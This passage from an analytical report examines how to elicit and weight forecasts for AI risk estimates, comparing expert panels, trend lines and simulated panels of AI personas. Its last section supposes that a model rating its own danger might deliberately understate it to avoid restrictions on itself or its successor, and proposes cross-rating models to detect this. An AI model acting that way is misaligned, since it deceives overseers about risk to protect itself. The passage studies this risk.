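Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A test score that passes a 2030 forecast early shows that the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until 2030. For example, LEAP's median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, and it is too early to show that this was too optimistic. A fair count would include only questions whose deadlines have passed.

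Forecasters have clearly tended to underestimate AI progress on benchmarks. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in a cash-prize tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website, underestimated this progress but overestimated growth in computing power and publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The AI Digest's forecasters also overestimated public concern about technology. Experts expected too much from AI in METR's first programming trial and in Active Site's laboratory trial.

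Revenue grew much faster than forecast, so people do not simply underestimate test scores and overestimate practical effects. In addition to the AI Digest's result, Todd notes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Forecasts from before the recent boom also seem less one-sided. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted 32 milestones, and judged that overall they had been "just right".

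### Clean energy

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made the opposite error about clean energy, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

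The domain experts in each field expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about energy. Their better record on AI may therefore reflect general optimism about technology as much as knowledge of AI. A developer should be wary of giving AI experts' forecasts extra weight only because AI has recently moved fast.

The two energy technologies also depended on building expensive equipment, while an AI company can raise a benchmark score by releasing one new model. Laboratory work and the spread of criminal tools may resemble energy projects more than mathematics tests. Two clean-energy questions are too few to settle this, but they are a good reason not to raise every forecast by as much as experts have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

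### How the choice of people and questions matters

Three groups forecast the same FrontierMath result for the end of 2025, which turned out to be 41 percent. The median forecast was 40 percent among the AI Digest's respondents, 31 percent among LEAP's experts and 27 percent among LEAP's public sample. The AI Digest's respondents came closest, although most had less impressive credentials than LEAP's experts. The AI Digest had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Half of all the AI Digest's respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

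The AI Digest respondents' enthusiasm may have helped them, but their results are not directly comparable with LEAP's because the AI Digest eventually showed people OpenAI's reported score of 24 percent, while LEAP used Epoch AI's figure of 19 percent. Within the AI Digest survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 did no better overall than those who expected them later. Choosing panel members because they expect fast progress would therefore be a poor substitute for scoring their forecasts.

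The choice of questions also affects whether experts appear to forecast too high or too low. Researchers build new benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, since a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. Scores on a new benchmark therefore have much more room to rise than to fall. When a benchmark is nearly solved, little room remains, and a forecaster who expects rapid progress to continue can easily guess too high, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. To check whether experts lean in one direction, an analyst should use seed questions about new benchmarks, nearly solved ones, and practical results.

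### When a trend line beats a panel

Extending a trend requires a choice of curve. A straight line adds the same number of points each month. But a test score cannot exceed 100 percent, so many analysts use an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, speeds up and then flattens. One common version assumes that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × t

where p is the share of problems solved and t is the time in months. The constant a sets the starting level and b the speed.

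Murphy and colleagues report that the best score on FrontierMath was about 1 percent in June 2024 and 19 percent in April 2025. An analyst in mid-2025 could have fitted both curves to these two points. The experts' figure for September 2026 in the table is a linear interpolation between their medians for 2025 and 2027.

| | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median expert | 31% | about 40% |
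| Straight line | 34% | 50% |
| S-curve | 77% | 98% |
| Outcome | 41% | 94% |

Both curves give higher scores than the experts forecast. The straight line was closer to the actual score at the end of 2025, and the S-curve was much closer nine months later. But a sensible analyst would have lost confidence in the S-curve after the first result. Refitting it to the April and December 2025 scores gives 67 percent for September 2026, still far below the actual score. Extrapolation would have reduced the experts' error but not eliminated it.

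Todd gives a related explanation for forecasts that were too low. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a reasonable hedge, but the faster trend continued. A forecast halfway between two trends may match neither, so a logic tree would handle the problem better by giving each trend its own branch.

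Trend followers also predicted the growth of AI's forecasting ability well. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that they had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled humans on the institute's own benchmark. A year earlier, de Neufville had suspected that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting.

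People can forecast more accurately than a trend line when they know why a number has moved. FrontierMath scores jumped from 2 to 24 percent within weeks when OpenAI announced o3. A straight line through that jump would have predicted a perfect score long before the end of 2025, but the AI Digest's median forecast of 40 percent was almost exactly right. The forecasters could recognise that a new kind of model had produced a one-off jump. Trends are also little use for forecasting events with almost no history, such as AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem or helping to cause an epidemic.

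To forecast the next hacking score, a developer usually has a series of earlier results and can use both trend extrapolation and expert judgment. The analyst could show each expert the trend, fitted with more than one curve, and ask for a reason whenever the expert's range departs from it. The analyst could also include the trend line in the panel as an extra expert, using its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles as answers to the seed questions. Cooke's scoring would then give it more or less weight than the human experts according to its record.

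## Whether accuracy on checkable questions carries over to the questions that matter

Scoring a trend line or a human expert on seed questions is useful only if a good score predicts good answers to the target questions. Cooke's performance weights depend on this assumption. A developer's seed questions might be about test scores due next month, while the target question is how much damage criminals could do with next year's model. Someone who predicts the test scores well could still estimate the damage poorly.

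Researchers have plenty of evidence on whether some experts consistently answer seed questions better than others. They have far less evidence on whether the same experts do better on target questions, because analysts mostly use expert panels for things that nobody can observe in time.

### Clemen's objection

Analysts first judged performance weights on the same seed questions they had used to set them. Weights chosen to suit a set of questions are likely to do well on that set, and these did. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies that clients had commissioned since 2006. In all but one, the performance-weighted pool had a higher combined score (accuracy multiplied by information) than the equally weighted pool.

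Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions that had not been used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the answer to the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but nine or more wins would occur 21 percent of the time if the two methods were equally good. Lin and Cheng later used the same procedure and found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies but no significant difference in 40.

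Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's figures and confirmed them, but suggested that removing questions one at a time puts performance weights at a disadvantage. Colson and Cooke illustrate the problem with a coin. One expert gives an 80 percent chance of heads and another gives 20 percent. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined forecast is 50 percent. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert has the better record on the remaining nine tosses and gets four fifths of the weight. The combined forecast of heads becomes

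0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The analyst then tests this forecast on the removed toss, which came up tails, an outcome the forecast gave only a 32 percent chance. The same thing happens with every toss, because removing a question always gives more weight to whoever answered it badly. The example doesn't show how much this bias affected Clemen's count.

Cooke instead took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each and split each study's questions in half. He set the weights on one half and tested them on the other, then did the reverse. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons, which would happen about once in 800 times if the methods were equally good. That figure overstates the evidence because both comparisons in a study involve the same experts. Performance weights won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two, and won one of the two in the remaining two studies.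 Leaving out those split studies, nine or more wins in 11 would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time.

Clemen also asked whether the method encourages experts to be honest on each question. Cooke replied that rewarding individual answers is a different goal from finding people whose probabilities are right overall. In his example, two experts forecast rain for 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. When the second gives a probability of 55 percent or more, it always rains, and when the second gives 45 percent or less, it never does. Under a common scoring rule that marks each day separately, the second expert scores higher, 0.835 to 0.665. Cooke considers this a flaw because the second expert's probabilities are badly wrong. But that expert separated wet days from dry ones perfectly, which many users would value more than calibration. Which experts count as accurate therefore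 depends partly on how they are scored.

### Cross-validation on 49 panels

Cross-validation splits the seed questions into a training set, which determines the weights, and a test set, which checks them. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights overall in 45 of them. Colson and Cooke found that small training sets produce erratic weights, so they put 80 percent of the questions in the training set. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for training. For each split, the analyst scores the performance-weighted and equally weighted pools on the remaining two questions. The analyst then averages each pool's scores across the splits and divides the performance-weighted average by the equally weighted one, so a ratio above 1 favours performance weights.

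In 26 of their 33 studies, Colson and Cooke found a ratio above 1. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and the ratio exceeded 1 in 42 of the studies. If the methods were equally good, this would happen about once in five million times. The geometric mean of the ratios was 1.63. Cooke invented the method and helped write both papers, but the data are public, so critics can repeat the analysis.

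The performance-weighted pools' whole advantage came from narrower ranges. Their average accuracy score on the test questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the equally weighted pools. In Cooke's simulations (*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, 2013), perfectly calibrated experts averaged 0.50 on five questions, and experts whose 90 percent ranges missed the truth 20 percent of the time averaged 0.41. With two test questions, as in a study with ten seed questions, the same formula gives averages of 0.56 and 0.48. It is therefore likely that the performance-weighted pools were somewhat overconfident and the equally weighted pools were about right.

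Many clients would accept slightly worse calibration for much narrower ranges. A developer setting a safety margin has less reason to, because a 95th percentile that is too low could leave a dangerous model without safeguards. It would be safer to calculate both pools and examine any large difference between their upper ends.

The results also varied widely between studies. The typical ratio was 2.1 when the panel's best expert had an accuracy score above 0.5, and 1.2 otherwise. In a study of surgical procedures, the performance-weighted pool did much better than the equally weighted one on the questions used to set its weights, but its combined score on test questions was less than half as high.

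An expert's weight can depend heavily on which seed questions are used to calculate it. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which gave 560 possible training sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight from at least one training set, and for seven of them it ranged from none of the weight to all of it. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method but not a specific set of weights, which is what a developer has to rely on.

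### Errors in the central estimate

The scores in Cooke's method don't reward an expert for giving a median close to the truth. In 2019, Cooke and colleagues checked whether performance weights improve the central estimate anyway. Their baseline was a simple average of the experts' medians, which is roughly what an analyst gets by asking everyone for a best guess. They reported that the median of the performance-weighted pool improved on this baseline by 58 percent, the median of the equally weighted pool by 29 percent, and a performance-weighted average of the experts' medians by 43 percent. In the version published in 2020, the figures for the two pools were higher, at 65 and 46 percent.

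An improvement of 65 percent means that the simple average's typical error was 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool, so the pool reduced the error by 39 percent. The equally weighted pool reduced it by 32 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts for ranges and pooling them, and performance weights cut the remaining error by only about 12 percent. That figure may be too high, because the papers describe no separate test questions for this comparison. Eggstaff and colleagues did use separate test questions, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74 percent of their predictions.

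One seed question shows how much pooling can help. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but both pools had medians close to 200.

### Whether experts differ only by chance

If experts' scores differed only by luck, perhaps because one expert was tired or the questions happened to suit another, there would be no reason to weight experts by score. Cooke and colleagues call this possibility the random expert hypothesis and test it by shuffling answers. For each seed question, they randomly reassign the panel's answers to imaginary experts, so each imaginary expert has a mix of different people's answers. They do this 1,000 times for each study and score every shuffled panel.

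If some experts are consistently good and others consistently poor, shuffling their answers should make everyone mediocre. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies, and the chance of 20 or more is less than one in ten trillion. Cooke and colleagues estimate that differences between experts might still be due to chance in about a fifth of the studies.

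This is very strong evidence that experts differ by more than luck on seed questions, but weaker evidence that they differ in a general skill. Suppose an expert wrongly believes that AI progress has stalled and therefore misses six of ten seed questions about new models. Shuffling spreads those misses across the panel, so the real panel looks different from the shuffled ones. But all six misses come from one mistaken belief about AI, and the expert might answer questions about criminals or laboratories as well as anyone.

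Rejecting the hypothesis does not rule out that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does. Even when some experts are better, a short test can pick the wrong ones, and averaging many people's judgments can cancel their errors. In Cooke's 2013 simulations, a severely overconfident expert, whose 90 percent ranges contained the truth only 60 percent of the time, outscored a perfectly calibrated one in 14 percent of tests with ten seed questions and 24 percent of tests with five.

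### A method based on consensus

An analyst can avoid weights by asking the panel to agree on one distribution. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is a widely used procedure for this. The experts first declare their interests, share their evidence and learn how to express uncertainty. Each then gives a private judgment, and a facilitator shows these to the group for discussion. If the experts can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This resembles the SSHAC process, in which experts try to represent the views of an informed community.

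Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with Cooke's method while planning a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. Three specialists answered ten seed questions separately and then again as a group. To make the comparison fair, the analysts set Cooke's weights for each question using the specialists' answers to the other nine. The table gives the error of the medians and two scores for the whole distribution.

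| | Squared error of median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Cooke's weights | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on both scores for the whole distribution, and Cooke's weights gave the best medians. With three experts and ten questions, these differences prove little. The weights for each question also came from the other nine, a procedure that Cooke considers biased against performance weights. The group answered each question a second time after seeing everyone's first answers, but any discussion-based method would have this advantage in practice.

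The study also shows how a badly worded question can distort the weights. Four of the ten questions asked for a number of people per 100,000, and the other six asked for a percentage. One expert's answers to those four differed greatly from the others', possibly because of the change of scale. Cooke's method gave this expert no weight, but without those four questions it would have given them 45 percent, more than either colleague. In the SHELF discussion, the experts' views on these questions moved closer together.

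Discussion also has dangers. The group's ranges were usually narrower than the pools', which could mean that the experts had learned from one another or become overconfident together. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) also warn in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* that strong personalities can dominate and that some experts may hide their real opinions. Agreement on AI risk may be impossible. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament discussed such risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side changed the other's views much.

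### Forecasting records and estimates of AI risk

No published elicitation of AI uplift appears to have used Cooke's weights. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists performance weighting among the standard methods in high-stakes fields, but the expert studies it cites for turning AI test scores into risk estimates are SaferAI's, which had no seed questions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls it an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much an AI ability helps with a particular step of a cyberattack. It also notes that elicitation is costly and that too few experts understand both AI and the relevant danger.

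Two forecasting projects scored people on checkable questions and also asked them about risk, which provides indirect evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared how accurate the 2022 tournament's participants were on the 38 questions with known answers to their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. A developer therefore can't use these records to decide whether to believe the people most worried about AI or those least worried.

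Accuracy could still carry over despite this result. Suppose the true risk is 1 percent, good forecasters all say about 1 percent, and poor ones say either 0.01 percent or 30 percent. Accuracy could then be uncorrelated with the level of the estimate, even though the good forecasters are right. If accuracy carries over, accurate forecasters should at least agree more closely with one another than poor forecasters do, so the spread of their estimates is as informative as the average.

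The accuracy scores are also imprecise, because they are based on only 38 questions and one surprise about language models affected several of them. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected real skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15. A study of 169 people would miss a correlation that small about half the time. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which will allow a better test, though still not of the forecasts about risks by 2100.

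In the second project, the survey about Active Site's laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues ranked the 77 forecasters by accuracy on 12 questions and picked the top 15, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Before they knew the trial's result, these 15 put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for all 77. Half of the top group gave answers between 0.01 and 0.725 percent, a 73-fold range. The corresponding range for all 77 was 200-fold.

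Both differences could easily be due to chance. A random group of 15 of the 77 forecasters would have a median of 0.18 percent or lower roughly 20 to 40 percent of the time, depending on how the answers are distributed between the published quartiles. The top group had ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Superforecasters gave much lower estimates than domain experts in the earlier project on human extinction, so the lower median may reflect the group's makeup more than its accuracy.

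Another, more direct explanation is that people who expected few beginners to succeed in the laboratory did well on the trial questions and would, for the same reason, expect fewer outbreaks. If this were the main reason for the gap, the gap should have narrowed once everyone knew the trial's result. But the top group's median fell to 0.10 percent, while the median of all who answered again was 0.2 percent. The forecasters therefore probably also disagreed about things the trial could not test, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

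### Choosing seed questions for AI

Cooke and colleagues advise analysts to start from the target question and imagine an experiment that would answer it, even if nobody could carry it out. This often leads analysts to similar experiments that researchers have already done but not yet published. For example, a developer who wants to know how much AI would help criminals write malware can't run the experiment with criminals, but a university may have just finished one with students. Cooke and colleagues recommend including a subject specialist on the analysis team to help find questions based on such experiments. In their ice-sheet study, agreeing on the best set of questions took longer than writing them.

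| Type of seed question | Judgment it tests | Main weakness | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished benchmark results | How capable AI models are | Weak link to real harm | Scores become public or reach the maximum |
| Results of preregistered trials | How much AI helps people | Few trials, each with closely related results | Newer models replace the ones tested |
| Incident counts | How much harm occurs | Many incidents go unreported | Detection or reporting rules change |

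Among answers to checkable questions, unpublished benchmark results are the easiest to obtain, because developers test every new model. Employees who have seen the scores can't be tested on them, so these questions suit outside experts best. Accuracy on them would help identify people who can forecast the next hacking score, but it would be a poor basis for weighting judgments about ransomware losses, which depend on criminals and their victims as much as on AI.

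In a preregistered trial, researchers publish their plan, including what they will measure, before collecting data. Trials are closest to the uplift questions that developers need to answer. The analyst should ask experts to predict the result the researchers will observe, such as the number of successful participants, rather than the true effect, which even a large trial leaves uncertain. Because a dozen questions about one trial would be closely related, it would be better to ask two or three about each of several trials, including cheap ones that people can do on a computer.

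Incident counts are closest to real harm. An analyst might ask how many ransomware attacks a security company will record next quarter. But many such numbers change slowly, so an expert can score well by predicting that next quarter will resemble the last. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. Weights based on such questions could favour people who never expect sudden change, even though safety margins are meant to protect against it. The analyst could include counts from periods just after the release of a much stronger model, when the no-change rule is more likely to fail.

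AI seed questions can expire during the elicitation. OpenAI's announcement of o3 changed the forecasts in the AI Digest's survey while people were still answering. An analyst using Cooke's method would have to drop such a question or score it only for those who had answered earlier, and losing one question can change the experts' weights a lot. In a study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, one expert had 77 percent of the weight with all 23 seed questions. Removing one question changed this to between 41 and 100 percent, depending on the question. An AI panel therefore needs spare questions, and the analyst should recalculate the weights with each question removed in turn.

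Experts' scores can also go out of date. In 2025, sceptics would have scored well on questions about METR's first programming trial and Active Site's laboratory trial. Weights based on those results would have given the sceptics more influence just before the faster progress of 2026. A developer should probably rescore its experts with each new generation of models, and keep the older scores to see whether the same people keep doing well.

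Rapid change lets a developer check within months whether accuracy carries over. Suppose the panel answers 30 questions. Twenty cover benchmark results due within a month, and the experts' accuracy on these sets their weights. The other ten cover uplift trials and incident counts due over the following six months. If the experts with the most weight also do best on those ten, the developer has direct evidence that skill at predicting test scores extends to judging real effects. If they do no better than their colleagues, equal weights would be the safer choice for questions about harm. Each expert would have to give 90 numbers, fewer than half as many as SaferAI's experts gave in a single round.

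## Using AI models as members of the panel

A developer that wants fresh estimates for every new model will struggle to get them from people. Specialists who know both AI and cybercrime are scarce, and Murray and colleagues write that each attack scenario takes weeks or months of part-time work. To reduce the work, SaferAI left out questions about attack steps that already succeed at least 85 percent of the time. By the time a panel finishes, the developer may have released another model. Some researchers have therefore put the same questions to AI models.

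### How Scalable Delphi works

*Scalable Delphi*, which two researchers at the CISPA security research centre in Germany proposed in February 2026, gives every role in a Delphi study to an AI model. The human analyst supplies only the question, the evidence and a set of personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary experts. The cyber panel had five, including a malware analyst from an antivirus laboratory and a former intelligence officer. The study then runs as follows:

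1. The same AI model answers once as each persona, giving an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons.
2. A mediator, also an AI model, summarises the spread of the estimates and the main arguments without saying who made them.
3. Each persona reads the summary and confirms or revises its estimate.
4. The analyst takes the mean or median of the final answers.

In symbols, persona j's estimate in round r is

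q(j, r) = M(Q, E, πⱼ, F)

where M is the AI model, Q the question, E the evidence, πⱼ the persona and F the feedback from the previous round. In the first round there is no feedback, so apart from chance variation in the model's output, the panelists differ only in π.

Repeating SaferAI's two-round ransomware study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11.

### Three checks on the simulated panel

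Nobody knows the true answers to the target questions, so the paper tests whether the panel has properties that any reliable estimator should have.

Panels of AI models have estimated checkable numbers fairly accurately in tests. Researchers hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark, showed the panel the other systems' scores and asked for the missing one. Across three benchmarks, panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other scores was off by 12 to 20 points. Memorized scores do not explain the result, because the models' errors were about three to four times as large when they had to recall Cybench scores without any context.

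The ranges were much less reliable, containing the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest error occurred when the hidden system was stronger than every system the panel had seen. Developers are usually in this situation with a new model.

A reliable panel should also do worse with less evidence, and this one did. With full information, the correlation between estimated and actual Cybench scores was 0.97. Without the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, it was −0.22. (Guessing the mean of the remaining scores also produces a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers that mean.) Most of the improvement came from the systems' names, while a description of the benchmark barely helped. The panel therefore did well mainly because it knew which AI systems were strong. That knowledge helps predict test scores but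 provides little information about criminals.

The last check compares the models' estimates with those of human experts. In SaferAI's malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by almost 17. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were higher and differed from Group A's by about 13 points. In the ransomware study, both AI panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but not always for quantities. The table gives median estimates for an AI model that can solve the hardest exercises. Its last row is the product of the two medians.

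| | No AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

GPT-5.1's answers imply about four times as many attacks as without AI, and Claude Opus 4.1's imply almost 80 times as many. Both panels listed the same obstacles to growth, such as law enforcement and a limited number of victims, so a developer could not have decided which estimate to believe by reading their reasons.

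### SaferAI's simulated experts

SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas to estimate the effect of AI in its other eight attack scenarios. It ran only one round because a second did not noticeably improve the answers. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

The simulated panel also answered the ransomware questions, so Murray and colleagues could compare it with their nine human experts. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, and in some cases the humans' estimate of the increase in total losses was more than ten times the simulated panel's.

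The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. As the hypothetical AI model became more capable, the humans gave more weight to extreme losses, but the simulated experts did not. They sometimes estimated less risk from an AI model that could solve harder exercises, even though the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too.

In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated panel's answers implied that the AI of late 2025 would reduce expected losses. Its written reasons included the possibility that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the panel had replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which can lower a mean even when the best guess rises. For example, under the formula in SaferAI's method, the baseline of 10 criminal groups with a range of 1 to 40 has a mean of 13.5,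 while a best guess of 11 with a range of 8 to 14 has a mean of 11. For a safety margin, losing the upper end of the range is worse than a moderate error in the best guess.

### The forecasting record in 2026

AI models have improved very quickly at ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters using the Brier score, which is the average of (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported scores of 0.101 for the best AI model and 0.081 for superforecasters.

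By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If the best system, from Cassi AI, were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 percent of the time.

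Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters (bots). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* put the lead at 1.25 points in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put it at 0.26 points that summer. Neither 2026 lead was statistically significant. Choosing good bots mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

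Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone, although teams do better. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. Neither objection applies to the Metaculus results, which use new forecasts from a human team each season.

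Good Judgment's other objection is that AI systems may simply copy the going price on ForecastBench questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which make up about half the total. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat the price. This objection matters more for safety margins than the first, because there is no market price for a criminal group's chance of success with next year's AI model.

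### Conditional forecasts, rare events and questions without answers

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses kinds of forecasts on which AI is still largely untested, including the conditional forecasts that SaferAI's method uses throughout. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional forecasts in about late 2025, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that the models were still behind the best superforecasters and would probably improve gradually.

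Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Its developer tests it, then releases it 90 percent of the time if it is safe and 20 percent if it is dangerous. A serious attack follows the release of a safe model 1 percent of the time and of a dangerous one 10 percent. The chance of an attack, given that the developer releases the model, is 2.6 percent, because a release suggests the tests went well. If the developer skipped the tests and released the model anyway, the chance would be 5.5 percent. A developer who used the conditional forecast to justify skipping the tests would underestimate the risk by about half.

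The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe what happens, which they can't do with the real world.

AI forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. Alexander gives an example of an underestimate from summer 2026, when the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. An AI panel may repeat the human experts' error on this subject.

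Rare events pose a different difficulty, because ordinary scores barely register mistakes about them. If an event has a true probability of 0.1 percent and a forecaster says 1 percent, the error adds on average

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.00008

to the Brier score for that question. The gap between the best AI model and the superforecasters in October 2025 was about 250 times as large. An AI system could therefore match superforecasters on ForecastBench and still be wrong by a factor of ten about every epidemic. Tournament habits may make this worse. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that 38 percent of winning bot makers in autumn 2025 set limits on how extreme a forecast could be. A bot that never went below 1 percent could not express the biosecurity panel's median of 0.3 percent.

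Some target questions never resolve. For example, an attacker's chance of success under stated assumptions is a rate, and one successful attack is consistent with a rate of either 20 or 80 percent. *Scalable Delphi* acknowledges that its checks provide only partial validation for such questions.

### Why agreement between personas means little

Five personas running on one AI model share its training and therefore many of its mistakes. In the repeated ransomware study, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per question in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, personas on the same model differed by only 0.5 points, so a developer who had run only one model would have seen near-perfect agreement, but the two models were still 4.4 points apart.

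The first-round differences allow a rough estimate of how much five personas are worth. If variance is proportional to the square of the difference, the correlation between the errors of two personas on one model is

ρ = 4.8² / (4.8² + 2.4²) = 0.8

and the effective number of independent panelists is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For five personas on one model, this gives the equivalent of 1.2 panelists, and adding more personas could not raise it above 1.25. One persona on each of two models would be worth two panelists if the models' errors were independent. *AI forecasting in 2026* likewise found little or no gain from multiple personalities and a clear gain from combining models from different companies.

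Models from different companies can make the same mistake. One ransomware question stated that 30 percent of victims pay, and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, and the human experts answered it that way. Four of the five personas on GPT-5.1, and four of the five on Claude Opus 4.1, instead started from 30 percent of $550,000, or $165,000. The fifth Claude persona was the only one on its panel to read the question correctly. It started with $575,000 but abandoned that reading during the discussion, cutting its estimate to $275,000 after learning from the summary that it was an outlier.

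Human experts also share sources and assumptions, and can talk one another out of a correct answer. With a simulated panel, though, analysts can inspect the reasoning and run the panel again. When the researchers reworded the ransom question, every persona's first estimate was within 6 percent of $550,000. A developer could use a simulated panel to find ambiguous questions cheaply before putting them to human experts.

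*Scalable Delphi* recommends judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between models, not by the final spread. An analyst using Cooke's method could also count all the personas run on one model as a single expert. Simulated experts can answer hundreds of seed questions, which would measure their calibration far better than the ten questions human panels often get. But it would be hard to find that many unrelated questions whose answers the models have not seen.

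### When a model estimates its own danger

Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how much harm criminals could do with the AI of its day, at a level of ability defined by its own Cybench score. A model judging AI at its own level may be a poor judge even if nothing in its training makes it play down danger, because its training data end before its release and contain almost nothing about what people later manage to do with it. Its developer may also have trained it to describe itself as safe, or it might deliberately give a low estimate to avoid restrictions on itself or its successor.

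The existing comparisons do not show a consistent bias. On the ransomware quantities, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower estimates than the human experts, and Claude Opus 4.1, from the same company, gave much higher ones. SaferAI described the attackers' AI by the hardest exercise that AI could solve and called it hypothetical, which may have limited any tendency of the estimating model to protect itself. But neither study was designed to detect such a tendency.

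One way to look for it is to have models rate each other. Suppose models A and B estimate a criminal group's chance of success with each of them:

| | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|
| A's estimate | 40% | 50% |
| B's estimate | 55% | 53% |

A's estimate for B is 3 points lower than B's own, so A may give lower estimates in general. But A's estimate for itself is 15 points lower than B's estimate for A. The extra 12 points suggest that at least one of the models rates itself as less dangerous than the other does. Adding a third model would help show which one.

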